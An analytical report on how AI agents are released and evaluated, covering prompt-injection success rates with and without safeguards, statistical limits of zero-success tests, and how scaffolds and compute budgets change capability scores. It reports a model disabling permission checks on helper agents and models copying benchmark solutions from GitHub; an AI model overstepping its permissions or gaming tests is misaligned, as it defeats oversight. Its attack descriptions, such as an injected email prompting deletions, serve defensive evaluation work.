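The main argument for a product-first release is that the company can watch how people use a capability while its own safeguards are in place. But Operator could have revealed little about OpenAI's four API risks, because its users could not rewrite the system message, connect the model to their own computers, or run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI studied those risks by giving testers access to the API and asking them to try to misuse it, which it could have done without releasing Operator first.

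Developers learn more from a product than from an API about which mistakes people notice and which warnings they ignore. For example, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue in Claude Code only once people were using it, and then added new safeguards. It also planned to use examples from the Chrome pilot to refine its classifiers and to train later models to recognise attacks. API customers benefit from lessons used in training when they get the next model, but they may not get safeguards built into the product's software, such as the action classifier in Claude in Chrome.

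The time before wider release also matters, because a developer learns little about unusual failures in a day. Anthropic had three months with the first Chrome testers before it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. OpenAI had 47 days with Operator before the API preview, and one day with GPT-5.5.

Controls other than the company's own were also in use before these launches. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, and the head of one, the drug-research company Axiom Bio, spoke of using it "in our harness". So third-party agents were running on the model before ordinary ChatGPT users had it. OpenAI probably learned more about the API from this early access than from a day of public use in its products.

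### What an API-first release offers

The case for opening the API first depends on its users being technical and working on a small scale. Only the developers meet the first condition. The clerk who uses the invoice agent is no more technical than someone who installs a browser extension, and may not know that the agent runs on a preview model.

An API does not keep a release small by itself either, as OpenAI's warning about bulk fraud shows. The model developer has to limit access, as OpenAI did with the Operator preview and now does with its specialist models. It offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, through the API. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind require approval, while GPT-6 Cyber requires setup through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. OpenAI's decision to offer these models through the API suggests that the API is not always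 the riskier route. For these models, OpenAI relies on knowing who the customer is and what they are authorised to do, which matters more than whether the model is part of an OpenAI product.

An API has a clear advantage for outside testing. Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, ran Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's computer-use models on the same web tasks. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, it measured 65.7% for Google's model and 44.3% for OpenAI's. The official leaderboard gave OpenAI's Operator 61.3%, and the difference between the two OpenAI scores might come from the scaffold, the evaluators or changes to the websites. Google reported that it could not test OpenAI's model on Android phones because it had no access. A narrow preview limits misuse but also excludes people who would check the company's claims.

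The objection that API-first releases leave the controls to customers is mostly right, but a model developer can open the API early and still supply some protection, as Google did with its monitor. Anthropic's decision to give API customers a ten-month lead is harder to defend, because it considered its own browser agent unready even with safeguards that many of those customers would not have had.

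### Commercial and computing reasons

OpenAI sells Codex to programmers, and it sells the underlying models to companies that make competing coding tools, such as Cursor. A few weeks' head start on a new model gives programmers a reason to subscribe to Codex. The release of GPT-5-Codex may be an example. For eight days, people who paid for Codex through a ChatGPT subscription could use the model, and people who ran the same Codex software with an API key could not, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). The agent's own safeguards can't explain that difference, because both groups used the same agent. The reason may have been technical rather than commercial, though. A key that works in Codex normally works in any other scaffold too, so giving those users access would have meant opening the model to every API customer.

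Partners' early access counts against a purely commercial explanation. Cursor's chief executive praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's launch announcement, so OpenAI had let a competitor test the model, although that is different from letting Cursor sell it.

Limited computing capacity is another plausible cause. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described adjusting its processor clusters to handle traffic surges. For GPT-5.5, it changed how it divides requests among processors, which sped up text generation by more than 20%. Opening the API adds demand that is hard to predict, because one customer can send automated requests all night. OpenAI's phrase "serving it at scale" could refer to this problem as well as safety. But a company short of processors can limit API use through prices and rate limits instead of closing the API. OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens (the pieces of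 text a model processes) and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4.

A company can also have commercial reasons to release the API first. It can sell API access as soon as the model works, before it has designed a browser extension that ordinary people can use safely. This could explain Anthropic's API-first release in 2024 at least as well as any theory about technical users.

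Both safety and commercial considerations explain why delays nearly disappeared after March 2026. OpenAI had built reusable cyber safeguards, so each new model needed less preparation. It had also moved coding and computer use into its main models, so a long safety delay now costs it much more than in 2025. Holding back Operator's new model that year affected only the few customers in the computer-use preview, whereas holding back GPT-5.4 would have denied every API customer OpenAI's best general model.

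## Measuring what the added safeguards achieve

A model developer that releases its own product first relies on the product's extra safeguards to prevent harm. Testers can check whether these safeguards work by running the same attacks on the same model with and without them. If nothing else changes, the safeguards account for the difference in the attack success rate.

### Reading a test with safeguards off and on

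In these tests, the attacker usually gets several attempts at each scenario, such as an inbox that contains a malicious email. The share of attempts that succeed measures the risk from a single attack, while the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds measures the risk from a persistent attacker and is usually much higher. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a desktop without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%. The rate for repeated attempts is more relevant to a fraudulent supplier who can send the wholesaler an invoice every week.

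The results also depend on which attacks testers use. Attacks developed against an old model may fail on a new one because they no longer fit it, even if the new model has other weaknesses. An adaptive attacker, who changes approach after each failure, is a harder test than a fixed list of known attacks.

The success rate also doesn't measure how much harmless work a safeguard blocks. A buyer needs to know this too, because a safeguard could stop every attack by blocking every action.

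### The browser test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains the most direct comparison available for agents. Anthropic used 129 web environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers and made 10 attempts in each. It kept the environments out of training and chose ones where the model would always encounter the attack. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. All the models ran in Cowork's scaffold.

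Anthropic did one set of runs with the additional safeguards removed and another with auto mode, which combines probes on incoming content with a classifier on outgoing actions. The table gives the results with "thinking" on, so the model reasons in text before it acts.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
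|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode reduced successful attempts from about 406 to one on Opus 4.8, and from about 48 to none on Opus 5. The table does not show how many harmless tasks auto mode interrupted, and Anthropic's published false-alarm rate is for Claude Code.

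Every copy of Cowork uses the probes, even when auto mode is off. The test therefore compares Anthropic's safest configuration with one it does not sell, in which all of these safeguards are off. A user who has turned auto mode off has a level of protection somewhere between the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, is a rough guide to that case. It gives results for what appear to be the same 129 scenarios, with the safeguards Anthropic was using at the time, which probably relied mainly on probes. Those safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, but in five of the scenarios the attacker still succeeded at least once.

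### How much the newer model contributed

With the safeguards off, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the success rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, a fall of 88%. This gain comes from the model, so API customers should get at least some of it when they switch. Turning on auto mode for Opus 4.8 cut the rate by more than 99%. With auto mode on, moving to Opus 5 removed one successful attempt out of 1,290, which could easily be chance.

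The two gains overlap, so each one's share of the improvement depends on which change comes first. If the model is upgraded first, the upgrade accounts for about 28 percentage points and auto mode for fewer than four. If auto mode is added first, it accounts for more than 31 points and the upgrade adds almost nothing. In this test, the model upgrade made no measurable difference for a Cowork user with auto mode on, but it would have been the main protection for a customer with no comparable safeguards.

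The model's share may also look larger than it is. Anthropic says that the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on other models. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on Opus 4.7. Opus 5 may resist them partly because they were written for a different model, and it would probably do worse against red-teamers who had put the same effort into attacking it.

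A newer model is not always more resistant, either. In May, the attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts on Claude Mythos Preview with thinking on and no safeguards, while the July figure for Mythos 5 was 29.7%. Resistance also depends on settings. Turning thinking off reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in a coding test. API customers choose this setting themselves, perhaps to save time or money, and may not realise that it affects security.

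Safeguards also reduce the rate of successful attempts by different fractions on different models, so a customer cannot assume that the improvement measured on one model will apply to another. In the May results, they cut successful attempts by 98% on Opus 4.8 but only by about half on Sonnet 4.6, from 50.7% to 23.6%. Anthropic trains its probes on a model's internal activity, so they may well work better on some models than on others.

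### What zero in 1,290 attempts can rule out

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though it noted that the result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode. A test with no successful attacks makes a high success rate unlikely, but it does not show that the true rate is zero.

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 1,290 fail is (1 − *p*)^1290. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.23%, or about one in 430. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same answer.

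However, the attempts are not independent, because 10 were made in each scenario. In the extreme case, either all 10 attempts in a scenario would succeed or all 10 would fail. The test would then amount to only 129 independent attempts rather than 1,290, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 2.3%, or one in 44.

With safeguards off, the successful attempts were strongly clustered. About 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios, an average of more than four per scenario. If every attempt had carried an independent 3.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 40 scenarios. After a standard correction for clustered data, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to at most about 310 independent ones. If the clustering is similar with auto mode on, the upper limit is between 1% and the 2.3% of the extreme case.

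The two limits have very different consequences when an attacker works in bulk. An attacker who sends the same poisoned invoice to 10,000 firms could expect up to 23 successes at a rate of 0.23%, and up to 100 at 1%. The wholesaler, which might receive one such invoice a year, would probably notice no difference.

Anthropic tested auto mode on 129 scenarios with seven combinations of model and thinking setting. Only two of about 9,000 attempts succeeded, both on Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that auto mode reliably stops these particular attacks, but more runs on the same scenarios would help only a little.

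The calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but Anthropic selected them. No such calculation can rule out the success of a new kind of attack, especially one developed by someone who has studied auto mode and can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

### Smaller effects in coding and computer use

For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, which got 200 attempts at each scenario. The safeguard was the probes without the action classifier. Thinking was on in these tests too.

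| Test | Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios with a success, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

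In coding, the probes cut successful attempts by roughly 70% on both models, but switching to the newer model cut them by 92%, so the model contributed more than the safeguard, unlike in browsing. The probes did little for Mythos 5, whose rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11.

The computer-use result for Opus 5 is too limited to support much of a conclusion. The rates of 0.54% and 0.25% represent 15 and seven successes out of 2,800 attempts, and each set of successes came from a single scenario. With thinking off, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on, a difference of one success that Anthropic reasonably treats as noise.

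The Opus 4.8 results are more informative. With the probes, a smaller share of attempts succeeded, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded rose by one. Anthropic explains that the extra scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, so the probes had not made matters worse. But they mostly slowed down an attacker who could keep trying. A firm using this kind of safeguard would benefit from also limiting how many attempts a stranger can make.

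The browser test used stronger safeguards, different attacks and far fewer attempts per scenario, so these percentages do not show that safeguards work better in browsers. The action classifier may explain part of the gap. If the May safeguards were mostly probes, though, it can't explain all of it, because those safeguards had already reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

The computer-use figures matter most to the software firm, because its agent gets Anthropic's default injection classifiers. Anthropic does not say whether these classifiers are the probes used in this test. If they are similar, the firm gets a useful but modest safeguard that falls well short of the zero result in the browser test.

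### Results from 2025

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for Operator in January 2025, adding one layer at a time. It used 31 scenarios in which earlier versions of the model had followed injected instructions. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Instructions in the prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model, which OpenAI had made more robust, was susceptible in 23%. Because OpenAI chose the scenarios for these past failures, the 62% overstates how often an ordinary attack would have worked.

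OpenAI then reviewed the remaining cases by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning, which the injection monitor caught. A customer who looked only at the final model's 23% would therefore overestimate Operator's exposure. An agent built without the monitor would lack the safeguard that caught the most serious case.

Safeguards also need testing on ordinary traffic, as the monitor's results show. OpenAI reports a precision of 90%, meaning that nine in 10 of the monitor's alarms in the test were genuine. But if one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, its rate of about one false alarm per 300 harmless screens would produce about 34 false alarms for each genuine one, and a user might soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

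In August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome on 123 cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. New mitigations cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that worked before the mitigations, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that let Claude act with few confirmations, so the results do not show how many attacks a user would have stopped. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields invisible to people, the mitigations cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

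Three months later, Anthropic ran a test that better separated the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. The company tested four models, each alone, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Attack success rates for Claude Sonnet 4 were 13.8% alone, 10.7% with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. For the newer Opus 4.5, they were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

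The original safeguards were much less effective against this attacker than the August result had suggested. They had halved the success rate in August, but in November they reduced it by about a fifth on Sonnet 4 and by only a twentieth on Opus 4.5. The attacks were different, so the safeguards had not necessarily become weaker, but a customer who had relied on the August figure would have expected too much of them. The improved safeguards cut the rate by more than 80% on both models.

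Anthropic changed the attacks in its browser test again in 2026, because the previous ones had a success rate close to zero against Opus 4.8. Professional red-teamers found new attacks, which succeeded 31.5% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 8.0%, but it came from a different test, so the two rates aren't comparable. The higher rate reflects a harder test and probably not a weaker model.

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to publish anything as detailed for its current agents. VentureBeat named Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers, broken down by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards. The software firm can therefore compare Claude with and without safeguards, but it has no similar basis for choosing between Claude, GPT and Gemini.

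### The same model in the API and in claude.ai

Anthropic also compared Opus 5 on the API, without a system prompt, with Opus 5 in claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. In these tests, the model answered questions and held conversations but did not act as an agent or operate a browser or a computer.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless responses | 96.34% | 98.54% |
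| Harmless requests: refusals | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Long conversations on child safety: appropriate responses | 86% | 99% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate responses | 69% | 90% |
| Long conversations on elections: appropriate responses | 91% | 91% |

In the first comparison, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, a relative drop of 60%. The tests of long conversations used a simulated user who gradually steered the model towards harm, and the model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout. On child safety, it failed in about 14% of conversations on the API and 1% in claude.ai. The system prompt made no difference on elections, and it slightly increased unnecessary refusals.

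Anthropic switched off its live probes and later monitoring for both versions, so the gap comes from the system prompt, not claude.ai's full set of protections. Thinking might also contribute to the gap, because the API figures combine results with thinking on and off, while the claude.ai figures include only results with thinking on.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar pattern. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did, and claude.ai's system prompt again improved its behaviour.

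Customers can close this gap much more easily than the one in the browser test, because they can write their own safety instructions. But the chat results do not show that the same instructions would protect an invoice agent. Prompting alone lowered Operator's rate from 62% to 47%, which suggests that instructions can help an agent somewhat, but that most of the protection must come from other safeguards.

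Anthropic reports results on users' misuse of agents without the extra safeguards, but no matching results with them. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests in Claude Code and 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks. These figures measure the model and, in Claude Code, its system prompt, but not how many of the remaining requests Anthropic's product safeguards would stop.

Testing can also show that a safeguard may no longer be useful. Claude Code used to add a reminder to the contents of files for the model to consider whether they were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after finding that it no longer had a measurable benefit for any model in Claude Code. An API customer that had copied it into its own scaffold could still be paying for the extra text.

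The injection tests also don't cover harm that starts with the model. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish the user's task. A safeguard that stops every outside attack in a test may still fail if the model can work around it.

### Why "without safeguards" does not describe a customer's agent

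Both columns of the browser test use Cowork's scaffold, which Anthropic designed, so they do not compare an API customer's agent with an Anthropic product. A scaffold affects how clearly the model can tell a web page from a message by the user. A customer that pastes the text of an invoice into the user's message makes that distinction harder, and its agent could do worse than the results in the column without safeguards.

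In May, Anthropic described a test of its models without product protections as a lower bound on the robustness of the deployed systems that use them. That is reasonable for Anthropic's own products, which add defences to the model, but not for every third-party agent, because a customer can also add weaknesses.

Customers can also get better results than that column shows. Anthropic's default classifiers may catch some injections if the customer has left them on. The customer may also have safeguards that Cowork lacks, such as the list of approved accounts, so an attack that Anthropic's checker would count as successful could fail to move any money.

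The customer's choice of model can matter as much as its safeguards. In the browser tests with thinking on and safeguards off, the rates ranged from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.93% for Sonnet 5. A firm that delays an upgrade to avoid retesting its agent could miss a large improvement.

To measure its agent's performance, the software firm would need to run the same kind of test in its own scaffold, first with its safeguards off and then with them on. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed would take about 300 independent attack scenarios, all of which fail. A small firm is unlikely to write that many, and copying one attack 300 times would not help. It could still learn a good deal from 20 or 30 realistic invoices, as long as it treated a result with no successful attacks only as a sign that there were no obvious weaknesses. Even if all 30 attacks failed, the true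 success rate could still be almost 10%.

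## Checking whether evaluations cover what customers can build

Capability scores, like the results of Anthropic's browser test, depend on the set-up used in testing. Testers run the model in one scaffold, with certain tools and a computing budget, usually a cap on tokens, turns, time or money. A customer can change all of these. If the customer's agent then scores higher, the model developer based its release decision on a score that was too low for that agent.

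### A scaffold built by one researcher

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verifies scores using puzzles it has not published. In February 2026 it announced a verified score of 72.9%, then the highest on its leaderboard, for a system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher.

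Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes the method:

1. The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts receive the grids as text and others as a picture, and some write a program that transforms the grids.
2. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest.
3. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads every attempt, including its reasoning, and picks two answers.
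4. The system combines the judges' choices into the two guesses that the benchmark allows.

The judges matter most when the models make the same mistake. On one puzzle, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers, and the judges picked the only correct attempt.

GPT-5.2 on its own, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.40. Land's system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 and cost about 20 times as much, at $38.99 per puzzle. In his table, Land attributes the leaderboard's 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to Poetiq, another outside developer, which used its own refinement scaffold at $30.57 per puzzle. That score can't serve as a third baseline, although Land treats it as a standalone model's score in his summary.

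Spending more does not produce such a gain by itself. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, cost $15.72 per puzzle and scored 54.2%, barely more than the ordinary model. Land's scaffold could have scored higher with a better judge and no new model. On the public puzzles, at least one of its attempts was correct for 86% of the test grids, but it submitted a correct answer for only 77%.

Solving grid puzzles is not a dangerous capability, and Land notes that newer models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. But in December 2025, when Land submitted his system, anyone judging these models by their own scores would have underestimated what one person could build with them.

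### Coding and cyber defence

Outside scaffolds have produced smaller and less certain gains in coding. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a scaffold from Meta and Harvard on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks from real software projects. With GPT-5.2, the scaffold solved 59.0% of the tasks, compared with the 56.0% OpenAI reported with its own scaffold. With Opus 4.5, it solved 54.3%, compared with 52.0% in Anthropic's scaffold. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 52.7% in the outside scaffold, slightly more than Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's.

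These gains amount to about 20 tasks, and many of the tasks were faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. For instance, some tests checked for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Models could also cheat, because the benchmark counted copied solutions as successes. One leading model copied published solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when GitHub was blocked. A scaffold with open web access could therefore raise a model's score without making it a better programmer. But an attacker would also use the web, so a test that blocks it could understate the risk.

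In cyber defence, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH, a scaffold that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across several models, scored 88.45% on CyberGym. CyberGym tests whether AI systems can reproduce real vulnerabilities in open-source software. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* gives scores of 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. A later announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex as the best combination MDASH had offered until then. If Microsoft used those models for the May result, its scaffold beat GPT-5.5 with older OpenAI models.

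Adding Microsoft's own cyber model later halved the cost and brought the score to 96%. But Microsoft AI labels the 96% an "any crash" score, so it may not be comparable with the 88.45%.

Which scaffold works better can also depend on the task. *ISO-Bench* (2026) tested agents on speeding up vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 46.2% of the vLLM tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and on 28.2% in TRAE, an outside scaffold. On the SGLang tasks, it succeeded on 26.7% in Claude Code and 80.0% in TRAE. A tester who used only Claude Code would have measured a third of the SGLang success rate that the model reached in TRAE.

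### When the developer's own set-up does better

An outside scaffold can also make a model look less capable than it is. ARC-AGI-3 puts the agent in simple games without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns to win. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

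OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with both the standard scaffold and OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, for about $19,000. Those two runs used different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so OpenAI's context management raised the score by about 36 points. Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management when reasoning effort was set to "none".

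The news coverage missed this distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own earlier report compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold.

ARC Prize is right to keep the standard scaffold for ranking models, because it puts every company's model under the same conditions. A release decision depends more on the best performance a customer could get. Customers could get it easily here, because OpenAI offers both settings in its API and recommends them to customers there. OpenAI also uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

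Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, shows a milder version of this. On its leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap small enough to be chance. *Benchmarks as Software* found a drop of up to 29.9 points when an OpenAI model moved from Codex to Terminus 2, but a larger budget per task closed the gap, because Terminus 2 was slower and the time limit had made it look less capable. Codex doesn't always score highest. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, on an earlier version of the benchmark, lists two outside scaffolds for GPT-5.5 at 84.7% and 83.1%, just ahead of Codex at 82.2%, with overlapping margins of error.

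The two scores for OpenAI's browser agent on Online-Mind2Web are harder to interpret. Google's model card reports 61.3% from the official leaderboard and 44.3% from Browserbase's run. The card says scores are for tools offered through an API unless otherwise noted, and it marks the 61.3% as "Operator". The higher score is therefore probably for the finished product and the lower one for the API version. The models may also have differed, because Operator was given o3 and the API version was not, but the card doesn't date the leaderboard run.

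Google's model gives a rough idea of how much the change of evaluator affected scores. It scored 69.0% on the leaderboard and 65.7% in Browserbase's run, a drop of about three points, while OpenAI's score dropped 17. On WebVoyager, another web benchmark, Google's model dropped nine points and OpenAI's dropped 26. If the change of evaluator lowered both companies' scores equally, that leaves 14 to 17 points to be explained by differences between Operator and the API version.

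That assumption is doubtful. Google published the comparison to promote its own model, and Browserbase's set-up may have suited some models better than others. In the same run, Claude Sonnet 4 beat the newer Sonnet 4.5 by six points, although Sonnet 4.5 does far better on desktop tasks. The gap is a reason to test the API version separately, but it doesn't measure how much better Operator's scaffold was.

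The table puts the main cases side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Cost, lower score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9%, model alone | 72.9%, Land's system, which adds two other models | $1.90 and $38.99 per puzzle |
| GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro | 56.0%, OpenAI's scaffold | 59.0%, Confucius | – |
| Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro | 52.0%, Anthropic's scaffold | 54.3%, Confucius | – |
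| Several models on CyberGym | – | 88.45%, MDASH | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3%, standard scaffold | 38.3%, OpenAI's settings | A sixth of the output tokens for the higher score |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, unpublished games | 62.7%, standard scaffold | 99.9%, OpenAI's context management | $26,098 and $18,817 for the whole test |
| OpenAI's browser agent on Online-Mind2Web | 44.3%, Browserbase | 61.3%, Operator | – |

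### What good elicitation requires

No tester can try every scaffold that customers will invent. To address this, guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, recommend that evaluators start with basic elicitation and then study the remaining failures. The guidelines advise evaluators to distinguish failures that a little more work would probably fix from those that reflect a real limit of the model. For example, if an agent solves a problem but submits the answer in the wrong format, its failure does not show that the problem is too hard for it. The aim is to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without having to make all of that effort first.

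METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives an example of this kind of check. The researcher read tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds. In some of them, the scoring had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs and searched all of them for cheating.

Testers also need to try different computing budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran agents with budgets far above the usual limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In its cyber tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. A low cap affects results most on long tasks. In one simulated attack on a corporate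 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of scores across budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

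Model developers' reports don't always give this much detail. Anthropic and OpenAI used their own proprietary scaffolds to produce their published SWE-Bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the scores are hard for a customer to reproduce. In its card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google names the source of every score, warns that results depend on the environment and the instructions, and puts the details of its set-up in a separate document.

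The same card says that Google did not assess the model under its safety framework because customers could use it only through a tool limited to browser and mobile controls. The tool limits what the model can do, but the customer still writes the loop and could have a stronger model plan the work and Google's model carry it out. An evaluation of the tool alone would not cover that agent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also includes elicitation among its commitments, so developers that sign it have to justify such choices to a regulator as well as to their customers.

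### How much margin a safety threshold needs

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once an agent can complete 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Testers give each attempt two million tokens and measure a success rate of 30%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold. This conclusion is safe only if the measured score plus the largest gain a customer could plausibly make is still below the threshold, so a gain of 20 percentage points would overturn it.

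Here is what happens if the gains measured elsewhere are added to the 30%:

| Source of the gain | Gain in points | Resulting score | Still below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucius, with GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 33.0% | Yes |
| Land's system, over GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 50.0% | No, exactly at the threshold |
| OpenAI's two settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 55.0% | No |
| OpenAI's context management, with GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 35.9 | 65.9% | No |

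None of these gains comes from hacking tasks, and nobody knows whether a gain on one benchmark predicts the same gain in percentage points on another. Percentage points may also be the wrong unit. Land's system eliminated about 42% of GPT-5.2's failures, and eliminating the same share of failures in this example would raise the score from 30% to about 60%. A developer that wants to assume the gain is small needs evidence from the kind of task the threshold covers.

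Some of the margin also has to cover sampling error. If the 30% came from 12 successes in 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If the true rate is 45%, a gain of five points would be enough to reach the threshold.

A customer could also reach the threshold by spending more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rates rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. AISI's own runs, which were limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If cost rose in proportion to the budget, an attacker could close a 20-point margin for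 about $130 per attempt on average.

Adding the scaffold's gain to the budget's gain would count some of the improvement twice, because Land's scaffold worked partly by spending 20 times as much. The safest approach is to test with a strong scaffold and raise the budget until the score levels off. A developer that can't afford this could act at a lower score. If the plausible gain is 20 points, it would have to treat a measured 30% as 50%.

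### Whether evaluators already test the worst case

Evaluators can reply that they already test models under harsher conditions than an ordinary customer could create. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A customer who wants help with hacking would usually run into refusals and classifiers that evaluators have removed.

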